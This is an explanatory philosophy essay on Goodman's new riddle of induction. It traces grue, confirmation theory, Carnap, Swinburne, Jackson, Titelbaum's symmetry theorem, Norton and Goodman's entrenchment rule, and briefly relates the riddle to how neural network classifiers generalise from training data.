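# Goodman's new riddle of induction and the concepts of learned predictors

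## What is Goodman's new riddle of induction?

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science about which patterns in past observations people may extend to cases they have not yet observed. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) raised it in a three-page note in 1946 and gave it its familiar form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he invented the word "grue" to state it. Philosophers have since proposed many answers. Scorzato (2025) adds another in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* and acknowledges that none has won wide acceptance in seventy years. Computer scientists now meet the same problem in systems that learn from examples.

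Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. A gem dealer who has handled thousands of emeralds, all green, expects the next one to be green too. On a natural account, each green emerald is an instance of the generalisation "all emeralds are green" and confirms it (makes it more credible), which in turn makes it more credible that unobserved emeralds are green. In Goodman's vocabulary, the dealer projects the predicate "is green". A predicate is a word or formula that is true of some things and false of others, and to project it is to infer that it applies to unobserved cases because it applies to observed ones.

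### Grue and bleen

In *The New Riddle of Induction*, the chapter of his 1955 book that sets out the puzzle, Goodman keeps the example of emeralds but replaces the predicate "green" with "grue". The definition uses a fixed future date t, say January 1, 2030. A thing is grue if it is observed before t and is green, or is not observed before t and is blue. "Bleen" swaps the colours, so a thing is bleen if it is observed before t and is blue, or is not observed before t and is green.

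| Stone | Colour | First observed | Grue or bleen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald in a museum today | green | before t | grue |
| Sapphire in a ring today | blue | before t | bleen |
| Green stone mined in 2031 | green | after t | bleen |
| Blue stone mined in 2031 | blue | after t | grue |

Every emerald that anyone has observed so far is green. Since people observed all of them before t, every one is also grue. So the dealer's records, read in the new vocabulary, are an unbroken run of grue emeralds, and each confirms "all emeralds are grue" in just the way it confirms "all emeralds are green". Now suppose a miner digs up an emerald in 2031 that nobody had seen before. If all emeralds are green, it is green. If all emeralds are grue, it is grue, and a grue thing that nobody observed before t is blue. The same stones support two predictions that cannot both come true. (Gemmologists reserve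 the name "emerald" for green stones, which would settle the matter by definition. The example ignores this, and marbles would do as well.)

The argument also works for objects other than emeralds and properties other than colours. In a footnote, Goodman defines an "emerose" as an emerald examined before t or a rose examined later. All emeroses examined so far are grue, so by the same reasoning roses examined after t will be blue. With suitable predicates, the dealer's emeralds confirm any prediction about anything. Words like "grue" and "emerose" are gerrymandered predicates, meaning that they group things people see no reason to group. Much of the dispute is about whether that is a defect in the words or only a fact about people.

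Many retellings define grue differently from Goodman. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026), for instance, defines it as green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter, so a grue emerald changes colour at midnight. Goodman's definition doesn't require any emerald to change colour. If all emeralds are grue in his sense, some are green and others are blue, and people happen to come across all the green ones first.

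The philosopher Rami Israel argued in 2004 that the colour-changing version weakens the riddle, because anyone may dismiss the idea that every emerald on Earth would change colour at once without a cause. Kowalenko (2011), in *Reply to Israel on the New Riddle of Induction*, answers that someone for whom the colour-changing predicate was simple would see no change at t and so would need no cause for one. He also points out that Goodman used both versions in print. Kowalenko seems right that both raise the riddle, but the original avoids distracting questions about the physics of gemstones.

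### The marbles of 1946 and the formal theory of confirmation

Goodman's 1946 note, *A Query on Confirmation*, uses marbles rather than emeralds. Someone draws one marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE Day (8 May 1945), and every marble is red. Let R be the predicate "is red", and let S be true of a marble if it is red and drawn by VE Day, or not red and drawn later. All ninety-nine marbles are instances of both R and S. If we project R, we predict that the marble drawn on day one hundred will be red, but if we project S, we predict that it will not be. Everybody projects R. Goodman asked for a general and rigorous statement of the difference between predicates that may properly be projected, which he called projectible, and those that may not.

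He added that the reference to a date is unnecessary. If a₁₀₀ is the hundredth marble, S can be defined as true of every red thing other than a₁₀₀, and of a₁₀₀ if it is not red. This definition does not refer to time or order, and the first ninety-nine marbles still satisfy both "red" and S.

Goodman aimed the note at work by Carl Hempel, Rudolf Carnap, Paul Oppenheim and Olaf Helmer, who in the early 1940s were trying to define confirmation as precisely as logicians had defined deduction. A deductive argument is valid because of its form. For example, "all A are B, this is an A, so this is a B" is valid whatever A and B stand for. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, hoped for "purely formal criteria of confirmation" that would not refer to the subject matter of the hypothesis or the evidence. He began with a rule from the French philosopher Jean Nicod: an object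 that is both P and Q confirms "all P are Q", an object that is P but not Q disconfirms it, and an object that is not P is irrelevant.

Hempel found faults in Nicod's rule and replaced it with a definition on which, roughly, a report confirms a hypothesis if the report entails what the hypothesis would assert about just the objects the report mentions. Take a report that a certain stone is a green emerald that someone observed before t. Restricted to that stone, "all emeralds are green" becomes "if this is an emerald, it is green", which the report entails. Likewise, "all emeralds are grue" becomes "if this is an emerald, it is grue", which the report also entails, and the form of the sentences does not distinguish the two cases.

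Numerical degrees of confirmation did no better, because they can change when the same evidence and prediction are described differently. The 1946 note describes a machine that tosses up one ball a minute, every third one red, and an observer who has watched ninety-six tosses. The observer then considers the prediction that the next three will be non-red, non-red, red. If the evidence is a list of single tosses, a third of them red, the Hempel–Oppenheim formula gives the prediction a degree of confirmation of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, about 15%. If the evidence is a list of thirty-two triples, each running non-red, non-red, red, the formula gives 1.

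Recording the order of the tosses isn't enough to make the second description better. Suppose the ninety-six colours had come in no pattern. A description that treated them as a single block would also record their order, but it would give degree of confirmation 1 to the prediction that the next ninety-six tosses will repeat the sequence exactly. Goodman credits this form of the example to Hempel himself.

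Hempel later conceded that confirmation cannot be adequately defined "by syntactical means alone", in a 1965 passage that Hooker quotes in *Goodman, 'Grue' and Hempel*. He illustrated this with ravens that are "blite", meaning black if examined before t and white otherwise.

Hooker thinks that Hempel conceded too much, at least about his own system. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are compatible, since both would be true if all emeralds were green and somebody observed every one before t. Hooker argues that no formal contradiction follows inside Hempel's theory, and that grue instead raises a very serious informal difficulty for every theory of confirmation. This saves Hempel's theory from contradiction but does little else, because anyone who expects to find new emeralds after t still has to choose between the two hypotheses.

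Boyce, in *On the Equivalence of Goodman's and Hempel's Paradoxes*, points out that the argument needs a further assumption. The step from "the evidence confirms that all emeralds are grue" to "the evidence confirms that emeralds nobody observes before t are blue" requires the principle that whatever confirms a hypothesis confirms everything the hypothesis entails. Hempel accepted this principle, but theories that treat confirmation as a rise in probability reject it. So the argument as it stands applies to Hempel's theory, while other theorists may be able to avoid it. They still have to explain why the observed emeralds support predicting that the next one will be green rather than blue.

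### Which regularities?

The older problem of induction comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, describes it as the question of what good reason we have to expect the patterns observed so far to continue. Hume held that no argument gives us such a reason, because past events do not logically restrict future ones. In his view, people predict as they do out of habit formed by repeated experience.

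Goodman was content with that kind of answer. People justify a deductive inference by its agreement with rules, he argued, and justify the rules by their agreement with inferences they are prepared to accept, adjusting each to the other until the two fit. He thought induction could have no stronger justification. The inductive rules still had to be stated, and he found Hume's account too vague for this because it based valid predictions on past regularities without saying which ones. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," Goodman wrote. For example, every word his audience had heard so far had come before the final sentence of the lecture, but he hoped this did not lead them to expect the same of every word they would hear.

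So the new riddle would remain even if someone solved Hume's problem by proving that nature is uniform and that observed patterns continue. The emeralds observed so far fit both a green pattern and a grue pattern, but at most one of these can continue among stones first found after t, and the dealer could not tell from the proof which one. Scorzato finds this more disturbing than Hume's problem because it shows that we cannot explain our own assumptions, whereas Hume showed only that we cannot guarantee the future.

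Goodman gives two more ordinary examples before introducing grue. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a lecture room is his parents' third son does not make it more credible that the other men there are third sons. The generalisations "all copper conducts electricity" and "all men in this room are third sons" have the same form, and each has a positive instance, but Goodman calls the first lawlike and the second accidental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) adds a second difference: if this spoon were copper, it would conduct electricity, but walking into the room would not make a man a third son.

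Goodman argues that using background knowledge to explain the contrast raises the same problem for broader hypotheses. The background knowledge is that samples of one material usually agree in conductivity, while men in an audience usually differ in how many older brothers they have. Experience with iron and rubber supports the broad hypothesis that every class of things of the same material is uniform in conductivity, which in turn supports the claim about copper. But the same experience supplies instances of another hypothesis, that every class of things that are either all of one material or all on a certain desk is uniform in conductivity. Nobody takes evidence about iron to bear on the miscellaneous contents of a desk. Explaining why requires saying that the first broad hypothesis is lawlike and the second is not, which is the distinction that needed explaining.

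One could object that a theory of induction need not rule out the prediction that emeralds will be blue, because nobody is tempted to make it. Goodman replies that people get along well enough without a theory of induction, but anyone who wants one cannot excuse its absurd results by promising never to act on them. The objection also assumes that everyone already shares the habit of projecting "green", which is much less safe to assume when a machine makes the predictions.

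### Learned predictors

A learned predictor is a system that makes predictions using rules fitted to examples rather than written by hand. The usual kind today is the neural network, in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers. Engineers give it training data, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and a procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs match the labels. To produce an answer, the network turns the input into intermediate sets of numbers, which are its representation of the input. Several rules may fit the training data equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it end up with one of these rules rather than another, such as the layout of the network or the adjusting procedure.

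Aaronson and colleagues apply grue to this setting. In their example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel of every training photograph happens to be red. The intended rule fits the data, but so does a rule that gives the intended answer when the corner pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. A network can represent one rule nearly as easily as the other. No one seriously expects a working system to fail this way, but the training data do not explain why it doesn't. Success depends on which hypotheses the learning procedure favours as defaults.

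Representations matter because they are the nearest thing a network has to concepts. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed a GPT language model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The paper suggests that the model had a representation of how colours are arranged and could use it to place the new ones. This is a reasonable inference, but a score on colour names leaves much open about what the representation is like. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) states the general difficulty that large networks have infinitely many ways to predict perfectly without forming any interpretable representation.

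### Different predictions, or different concepts

"The machine might think in terms of grue" can therefore mean two things. The machine might project grue, and so predict that an emerald first observed in 2031 will be blue. Or it might have grue and bleen as its basic terms and still predict green. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) states the ordinary expectation in those terms as "All emeralds are grue before January 1, 2030, and then bleen afterwards." That wording fits the colour-changing definition. On Goodman's own definition, the same expectation is that emeralds observed before t are grue and all others are bleen. Either set of basic terms can be combined with either prediction, so there are four possible predictors.

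| Prediction for an emerald first observed in 2031 | Basic terms "green" and "blue" | Basic terms "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| Green | "All emeralds are green" | "Emeralds observed before t are grue, all others bleen" |
| Blue | "Emeralds observed before t are green, all others blue" | "All emeralds are grue" |

The photographs allow the same four combinations. Suppose one internal number in a network is 0 for cats with a red corner and dogs with a yellow one, and 1 for the other two combinations, while a second number records the colour of the corner. The network needs both numbers to separate cats from dogs. When the corner is red, a first number of 0 means cat and 1 means dog, and when the corner is yellow, the meanings are reversed. This network would label every photograph as people do, without having any single number that stood for "cat".

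Philosophers disagree about how substantial the second kind of difference is. The philosopher of science John D. Norton argues that if someone restated all of science in grue-like terms, the restated claims and the ordinary ones would either describe the same physical facts or differ in a way that nobody could express.

An investigator can detect a network that has learned the wrong rule by testing it on a photograph with a yellow corner. If the network classifies every such photograph correctly, more photographs will not show whether it has a number for "cat" or only the scrambled pair, so the investigator has to examine the representation itself.

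## Can "grue" be ruled out because its definition mentions a time?

The obvious objection to "grue" is that we can't define it without mentioning a date, while "green" seems to need none. If this were a real difference between the two predicates, a theory of induction could forbid people to project predicates that need a date. Goodman answers that the difference appears only because we start from the words "green" and "blue".

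### The symmetry argument

Goodman defined "grue" and "bleen" in terms of "green", "blue" and the date t, but "green" and "blue" can also be defined in terms of "grue", "bleen" and t. A thing is green just when it is either grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t. The table gives all four definitions.

| Predicate | Among things observed before t, true of | Among all other things, true of |
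|---|---|---|
| grue | the green ones | the blue ones |
| bleen | the blue ones | the green ones |
| green | the grue ones | the bleen ones |
| blue | the bleen ones | the grue ones |

The first two rows have the same form as the last two. If "green" is exchanged with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout, each pair of definitions turns into the other, as Norton (2006) describes in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*. So someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to explain "green", but not to explain "grue" or "bleen".

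Other objections to the form of "grue" fail in the same way. One is that its definition joins two unlike conditions with an "or", but so does the definition of "green" in the third row. Another is that green emeralds found before and after t resemble each other, while grue ones do not. Norton points out that speakers of the grue language can have their own word for "the same", and by that standard only the grue emeralds match.

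Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, distinguishes terms that themselves contain a reference to a time from terms that someone could analyse into others that do. A rule against the first kind does not exclude "grue", because it is a single word and can serve as a basic term. A rule against the second kind excludes every predicate, including "green".

The ban would also exclude predicates that people project with good reason. Titelbaum's *Not Enough There There* (2010) gives the example of "at home", which applied to him at three different addresses in turn during graduate school. Anyone could still have predicted that he would be at home at the end of the day. Titelbaum also notes that Aristotelian physics gave inanimate objects a natural motion in a straight line below the Moon and in a circle above it. Newton and others had to discover that the same laws hold in both regions,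 which they could not have learned just by noticing that Aristotle's definition mentioned a place.

### Carnap's qualitative predicates

Rudolf Carnap replied to Goodman's 1946 note in 1947 by classifying the properties that a whole language can express. His language contains names for individual positions, such as points in space and time, and primitive predicates, which it leaves undefined. A property is purely qualitative if the language can express it with primitives and no names, as with "blue or not warm". It is purely positional if the language can express it with names and no primitives, as with "identical to a". All other expressible properties, such as "red and not identical to a", are mixed. Carnap tentatively suggested that purely qualitative properties are projectible and purely positional ones are not. He left the mixed ones for further investigation.

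This covers more than a ban on dates would. Goodman's dateless version of the marble predicate S, which makes an exception of the hundredth marble, a₁₀₀, is mixed because its definition names that marble. But the classification depends on which predicates are primitive. If S is primitive instead of "red", then a thing is red if it is S and is not a₁₀₀, or is not S and is a₁₀₀. In that case "red" is mixed and S is purely qualitative.

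Carnap also required the primitives to be logically independent, so that no combination of them is impossible. This keeps "red" and S out of the same language, since for any named marble either predicate determines whether the other applies, and so no single language yields both predictions. Goodman had already objected in *A Query on Confirmation* that a language containing only S is just as admissible as one containing only "red", and that it yields the wrong prediction.

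To exclude such a language, Carnap also needed to require that the primitives stand for simple properties, which nobody can analyse into simpler components. Goodman answered that he could make sense of analysis only relative to a starting point. S is complex if we start from "red", and "red" is complex if we start from S. MacBride (2021), in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, argues that Carnap was relying here on a metaphysics of simple properties, despite being famous for rejecting metaphysics, and that this anticipated David Lewis's appeal to natural properties. If MacBride is right, Carnap's first answer to Goodman already relied on more than logical form. It would depend on the claim that the nature of redness makes "red" the better primitive, which needs its own defence.

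### Pictures, and people who do not know the date

In a 1960 paper, Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein looked for the difference outside language. They imagined a Mr. Grue, whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen". An ordinary speaker can paint a sheet of paper green and use it at any date to show what green things look like. Mr. Grue apparently cannot do the same for "grue", because he needs a green sheet before t and a blue one afterwards, and he has to know the date to choose between them.

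Goodman's reply, *Positionality and Pictures*, appeared in the same issue. The problem with the argument is that it counts a sheet as unchanged if it stays green, whereas Mr. Grue would count it as unchanged if it stayed grue. If painted sheets stay green after t, only Mr. Grue needs a second sheet, but if they stay grue, and so change colour in the ordinary sense, only the ordinary speaker does. Who needs a second sheet therefore depends on how coloured things will behave after t, which is what the two disagree about.

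The colour-changing sense of "grue" is not Goodman's. *An Unnoticed Flaw in Barker and Achinstein's Solution to Goodman's New Riddle* (1981) argues that the two critics misread his definition and that their arguments are therefore irrelevant. On Goodman's wording, an emerald that someone examined before t is both green and grue, and it remains both afterwards if its colour does not change. To paint it, Mr. Grue needs to know the stone's history rather than today's date. Some of the original complaint still stands, because "this stone is grue" does not tell a painter which colour to use.

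In 1968, Richard Swinburne turned the complaint into a test. He called a predicate qualitative if people can tell whether it applies to a thing without knowing how that thing is related to a particular time, place or event, and locational if they cannot. "Green" is qualitative because someone who doesn't know the date can see that a stone is green. To tell whether the stone is grue, that person would also have to find out whether anyone had observed it before t, so "grue" is locational. When a qualitative and a locational predicate fit the observed cases equally well but lead to conflicting predictions, Swinburne's rule is to project the qualitative one. "Green" can be defined in terms of "grue", "bleen" and t, but this doesn't affect his test, which concerns how people apply a word and not how they might define it.

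This is a better argument than the one from pictures, and part of it can be tested. An experimenter could define a version of "grue" using a past date, say January 1, 2000. She could then give people a mixed tray of green stones, some first observed before that date and some after, and ask them to pick out the grue ones by eye. Nobody would expect them to do better than chance. Mr. Grue might insist that he simply sees grueness, but the experimenter could give him the same test.

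However, every such trial takes place before the t that matters, which is still in the future. To conclude that people's eyes will also sort newly found stones by greenness after t, we have to project "sorts stones by greenness" from past trials to future ones. But all the past trials are equally instances of "sorts stones by grueness", with the future t in the definition. So Swinburne has found a real difference between the predicates in how human vision works, but our knowledge of it rests on induction. His rule also needs a reason why predicates that people can apply without knowing the date should be the ones that hold in new cases. The limits of human senses are not obviously a guide to that. Titelbaum remarks that "odourless" would have seemed a fine natural property for much of history, yet the chemicals that people can smell have almost no scientific unity.

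### If nobody had looked

Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that the fault lies in the inference, not in the word "grue". Someone who has only seen lobsters on a plate has seen only red ones, but this is a poor reason to think that lobsters on the sea floor are red, because the ones on the plate would not have been red if nobody had cooked them. Under Jackson's condition, we may not reason from sampled things to unsampled ones if we know that the sampled things would have lacked the property had they not been in the sample. Statisticians take similar care that their way of choosing a sample does not affect what they measure.

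An emerald in the dealer's shop would still have been green if nobody had observed it before t. It would not have been grue, because a green thing that nobody observed before t is bleen. So the inference to "all emeralds are green" meets the condition, but the inference to "all emeralds are grue" does not. In *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, Warren (2021) counts this among the most popular answers to the puzzle and names Peter Godfrey-Smith as another philosopher who has defended a version of it.

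The proposal is appealing because it explains what is odd about "grue" by something investigators already worry about. But the dealer cannot check what colour the emerald would have been if nobody had observed it. She imagines the stone just as it is, only without an observer, and so keeps its greenness fixed. Mr. Grue would keep its grueness fixed and conclude that, had nobody observed it before t, it would have been blue. The dealer can reply that looking at a stone has no effect on its chemistry. This is a good reply, but it relies on general knowledge about stones, which people gained by projecting some predicates and not others.

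A second difficulty comes from the marble predicate S, which mentions a₁₀₀. The first marble in the sample is red and is not a₁₀₀, so it is S. Had nobody drawn it, it would still have been red and not a₁₀₀, and so still S. The same goes for the other ninety-eight. Both "red" and S therefore meet the condition, yet they lead to opposite predictions about the hundredth marble. A defender could widen the condition to cover whatever distinguishes the sampled marbles from the one in question. But here the distinguishing feature is being a₁₀₀, and it is hard to say what it would mean to suppose that the first marble had been the hundredth. Jackson's condition excludes the predicates that Goodman defined in terms of observation, but Goodman also had ways of defining such predicates without mentioning observation.

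### Titelbaum's theorem

So far the symmetry argument has gone case by case. Someone proposes a formal difference, and Goodman or a follower restates it in the other language. Titelbaum complains that Goodman examined only a handful of theories and said little about how to generalise, and he supplies a proof that covers every theory of a certain kind.

A theory of evidence can go wrong by making its results depend on the choice of vocabulary. On one deliberately silly theory, evidence always favours hypotheses that affirm more predicates over those that affirm fewer. Evidence would then favour hypotheses on which doors are open if the language had a word for "open" but none for "closed", and hypotheses on which they are closed if it had a word for "closed" but none for "open".

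The theorem concerns a relation between three things, which holds when evidence e favours hypothesis h₁ over hypothesis h₂. Titelbaum takes the relation to be objective, so that it does not vary with facts about whoever weighs the evidence. He makes these assumptions about it:

- If e favours h₁ over h₂, then e does not also favour h₂ over h₁.
- The relation holds between what the sentences express, so translating them into another language changes nothing.
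- In at least one case the relation holds although e, h₁ and h₂ are logically independent, meaning that every combination of truth and falsity among them is possible. Without such cases, evidence could favour a hypothesis only where logical connections already did some of the work.
- The relation treats all predicates alike. If e favours h₁ over h₂, the same is true of the three sentences that result from any reshuffling of the language's predicates, such as writing F for G and G for F throughout.

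The last assumption applies only to languages that are rich enough to express whatever bears on the favouring, and whose predicates are logically independent. Titelbaum also assumes that there is always a further independent property. If a language has no predicates about mass, we can add one that applies to objects whose mass in grams has a 3 in the first decimal place, then another for the second decimal place, and so on. Given all this, he proves that the third and fourth assumptions contradict each other.

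The proof constructs a language in which the two hypotheses swap roles. A complete description specifies, for every predicate, whether it applies, and so determines which of e, h₁ and h₂ are true. Suppose that three complete descriptions make h₁ alone true and five make h₂ alone true. Titelbaum uses extra independent properties to split one of the three into three narrower descriptions, which brings the first group up to five. If necessary, he does the same for the descriptions that make e true along with just one of the hypotheses. He can then pair every description on the h₁ side with one on the h₂ side.

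He then writes the descriptions out in a new language with two special predicates, F and G. Partners are worded identically except that one affirms G and denies F while the other affirms F and denies G. Descriptions that make both hypotheses true, or only e true, affirm both predicates. Swapping F and G everywhere makes the sentence for h₁ equivalent to the sentence for h₂, and vice versa, but leaves the meaning of e unchanged. If e favours h₁ over h₂, then by equal treatment it must also favour h₂ over h₁, which contradicts the first assumption.

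"The next emerald will be green" and "the next emerald will be blue" exclude each other, so they are not independent. Titelbaum shows that the proof still works for such pairs as long as other possibilities remain, and here they do, since the next emerald might be red. The dealer's green emeralds therefore favour the first prediction over the second only on a standard of support that treats some predicates differently from others before any emeralds come in. Titelbaum pictures evidence as a circle on a map of possible worlds. The evidence rules out the worlds outside the circle but does not rank those inside.

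No sensible person would use a language built on predicates as gerrymandered as F and G, but a theory that excludes such languages no longer treats all predicates alike. It adds something to the evidence, as the theorem shows it must. The proof uses simple languages, with finitely many names and one-place predicates and no words for "all" or "some". Titelbaum argues that some further apparatus would fit into the same framework, and nothing suggests that a richer grammar would by itself let us rank hypotheses neutrally on the evidence.

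He also derives the corollary that mutual adjustment, the method by which Goodman thought people justify their rules of inference, relies on a preference among properties that exists before the adjusting begins. Suppose someone starts with a list of favoured properties and some opinions about what supports what, then revises each in the light of the other, with the evidence held fixed. If different starting points can lead to different results, the result depends on the starting point as well as the evidence. If the process always ends at one true standard of support, the process itself must treat some properties differently from others.

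Titelbaum concludes that whether evidence supports one hypothesis over another also depends on something else, such as a person's language or prior (the probabilities held before the evidence comes in). The theorem doesn't require this conclusion. Support can still be an objective relation between the evidence and the two hypotheses if one gives up equal treatment, for example by holding that some properties are special by nature, though this raises the question of how anyone finds out which ones are.

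### What the symmetry leaves out

Norton accepts the symmetry of the definitions but thinks it matters much less than Goodman supposed. His main illustration replaces colour with handedness. Imagine that emeralds come as carved left hands, right hands and plain spheres, and that every emerald observed so far is a right hand. Call an emerald "reft-handed" if it is observed before t and right-handed, or not observed before t and left-handed. All the observed emeralds are then reft-handed too. The definitions are as symmetrical as those of "green" and "grue", but gloves reveal a difference that appears in neither definition. A glove that fits one right-handed emerald fits any other of the same size, whenever somebody finds it, while a glove that fits a reft-handed emerald observed before t will not fit a reft-handed one found later.

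To remove such differences, Norton has to imagine a very strange world in which every emerald has its own space and nothing, gloves included, can pass from one space to another. In that world, there is no fact about whether two emeralds in different spaces have the same handedness. "All emeralds are right-handed" and "all emeralds are reft-handed" both mean only that no emerald is a sphere. The symmetry is now complete, and there are no longer two hypotheses to choose between.

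The same kind of difference exists for colour. A photocell behind a green filter, wired to a lamp, will pick out green stones without a clock. A device that picks out grue stones needs a way of detecting blue as well, and a record of which stones people observed before t. Mr. Grue can describe the first device as one that lights up for grue stones observed before t and for bleen stones otherwise. His description is longer, but it adds no part to the device. (For a neural network, the corresponding question is which features its inputs make easy to use.)

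So the argument from symmetry rules out any criterion based only on the logical form of a predicate or its definition, and Titelbaum's theorem extends this to any standard of support that treats all predicates alike. Neither result shows that "green" and "grue" are alike in every respect, and human eyes, gloves and photocells can all be used to distinguish ordinary predicates from their grue-like counterparts.

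These facts cannot settle the matter for someone who has not yet made any inductions, because nobody has tried a glove on an emerald first found after t, or pointed a photocell at one. Norton relies on the fact that gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour, and he grants that asking how we know this leads to further inductions in gemmology and chemistry. He accepts this because he thinks facts about a particular subject, rather than a universal rule, license the inductions within it. The dealer likewise has good reasons to expect the next emerald to be green, but they depend on earlier inductions in which people were already projecting predicates like "green".

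## Does a predicate's record of past use justify projecting it?

In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman proposed that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not because people have often projected "green" and almost never "grue". He called a predicate's record of past projections its entrenchment.

Goodman thought his critics were already relying on past use. In reply to Barker and Achinstein's argument from pictures, he pointed out that people could adopt a drawing convention, such as black and white cross-hatching, that lets a single picture represent every grue thing. To exclude it, the critics would have to insist on the customary ways of drawing, which is an appeal to past use. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, takes this to be Goodman's main objection to rival proposals in general. Each picks out the right predicates only if we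 read its key term in the usual way, and so depends on custom.

### The rule of entrenchment

A person actually projects a hypothesis by adopting it after examining some of its cases and before examining the rest. A dealer who has seen a thousand green emeralds and concludes that all emeralds are green has projected "green". A philosopher who writes "grue" in article after article has not thereby projected it, so a familiar word can be poorly entrenched. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a word picks out rather than to the word itself, so every projection of the French "vert" adds to the record of "green", and a new synonym would have that whole record immediately.

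Goodman compares only hypotheses that are supported (some known case fits them), unviolated (no known case contradicts them) and unexhausted (some cases remain unexamined). When these conflict, he uses entrenchment to choose between them. Roughly, one generalisation of the form "All A are B" is better entrenched than another if one of its two predicates is much better entrenched than its counterpart and the other is at least as well entrenched.

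Goodman began with several rules and in 1970, with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler, reduced them to one. One hypothesis overrides another if the two conflict, the first is better entrenched, and the first does not conflict with any hypothesis that is even better entrenched. A hypothesis is projectible if all the hypotheses that conflict with it are overridden. If two equally entrenched hypotheses conflict and neither is overridden, neither is projectible.

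| Test | "All emeralds are green" | "All emeralds are grue" |
|---|---|---|
| Does some known case fit it? | Yes, every emerald examined so far | Yes, the same emeralds |
| Does any known case contradict it? | No | No |
| Do unexamined cases remain? | Yes | Yes |
| Record of the predicate before "are" | "emerald": long | "emerald": the same |
| Record of the predicate after "are" | "green": very long | "grue": almost none |
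| Result | Overrides the grue hypothesis | Unprojectible |

"All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" differ only in the records of past use of "green" and "grue". Entrenchment is a tiebreaker, and it does not protect old predicates from contrary evidence. If a miner found a blue emerald in 2031, it would violate "All emeralds are green" and rule that hypothesis out, however long "green" had been in use.

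### New predicates

Goodman's rule favors predicates with a long record of use, but it still lets science introduce new ones, because it excludes a hypothesis only when a better entrenched one conflicts with it. A new predicate can also inherit entrenchment from what Goodman calls a parent, a predicate that applies to whole classes of things, including the class that the new predicate picks out. "Bagful of marbles" is a parent of "marble in bag 12". Even if nobody has ever projected "marble in bag 12", it can inherit entrenchment because people have often drawn conclusions about bagfuls. Goodman compares inherited entrenchment only between predicates whose own records are about equal, so a well-entrenched parent cannot make up for the difference between the records of "grue" and "green".

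The case is harder when a new predicate competes with an old one over the same data. In Newton's physics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and collisions conserve the total. Relativity replaces this quantity with another that is almost identical for slow bodies but very different near the speed of light. If a physicist had measured only slow bodies, both conservation laws would fit her data. Under Goodman's rule, she would choose the older, Newtonian quantity, which is wrong for fast particles.

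Goodman could answer that a rule of induction only has to identify what the present evidence supports, and that measurements of fast particles would rule out the old law by violating it. That is fair, but Newton's mechanics also fitted badly with the theory of electromagnetism, which gave physicists a reason, independent of such measurements, to prefer relativity. It is not obvious how counting past projections could take such a reason into account.

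Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, offered counterexamples to the theory as a whole and to parts that it needs. He later argued that nobody can make the rule's notion of conflict clear. The notion is certainly difficult because, as Hooker noted, the green and grue hypotheses are compatible unless new emeralds turn up. "Conflict" therefore has to mean something like giving incompatible descriptions of a thing that actually exists, rather than logical contradiction, and we can only know by induction that there are emeralds left to find. The theory survived for some time, and Creath (1978), in *A Query on Entrenchment*, credited Goodman and his associates with ingenious defences against repeated attacks before raising a further obstacle to applying it.

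### Emeroses

Donald Davidson, in *Emeroses by Other Names* (1966), questioned whether the fault lies in single predicates. Goodman's emeroses are emeralds examined before t and roses examined later. A thing is "gred" if it is examined before t and green, or not examined before t and red. "All emeroses are gred" then means that emeralds examined before t are green and roses examined later are red. If we pretend that all roses are red, everyone expects this to be true. Yet "emerose" and "gred" are as gerrymandered as "grue", and neither has a record of past use. Davidson suggested that predicates may suit each other in pairs. On this view, "grue" suits "emerald" badly but would suit a predicate true of emeralds examined before t and of sapphires examined later.

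Goodman's single rule seems to allow "All emeroses are gred". The rival "All emeroses are green" fits every emerose examined so far and uses a much better entrenched predicate, but it implies that roses examined after t will be green, so "All roses are red" overrides it. Any other rival must also disagree with the gred hypothesis about either emeralds or roses, and "All emeralds are green" or "All roses are red" overrides it.

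This may not be a success for the rule. People accept that all emeroses are gred because they have seen green emeralds and, separately, red roses. The emeroses examined before t are all emeralds, and green emeralds are no evidence about the colour of roses. If a projectible hypothesis is one that its own instances support, the rule is too permissive here. Davidson's example would then be weaker too, because it would show only that two odd predicates can form a believable statement, not that they can form a lawlike one.

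### Describing a practice and justifying it

The most common complaint, according to Dorst, is that the history of a word is too accidental to support a logic of induction. At best, Goodman has described which predicates people project, without giving a reason to project them. A community that had always projected "grue" could apply the same rule to its own record and conclude that all emeralds are grue. The rule would support both their prediction and ours, although the two conflict about the emeralds of 2031. Counting only successful projections wouldn't help, because anyone who had projected "grue" onto emeralds would so far have been right as often as the dealer who projected "green".

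Goodman thought an accurate statement of accepted inductive practice was enough to justify that practice. This follows from his method of mutual adjustment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies with what philosophers later called "reflective equilibrium". The statement must also be informative. "Valid inductions use projectible predicates" is true but useless if the only way to find the projectible predicates is to ask which inductions are valid. Entrenchment looks more useful because anyone can, in principle, check how often people have projected a class. Goodman went further and held that a way of classifying things is right because it is entrenched, rather than entrenched because it is right.

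Goodman's position is consistent, but the dealer wanted more than to learn that her inference follows her community's practice. If she asks why unseen emeralds should conform to that practice, Goodman replies that there is no further question to answer.

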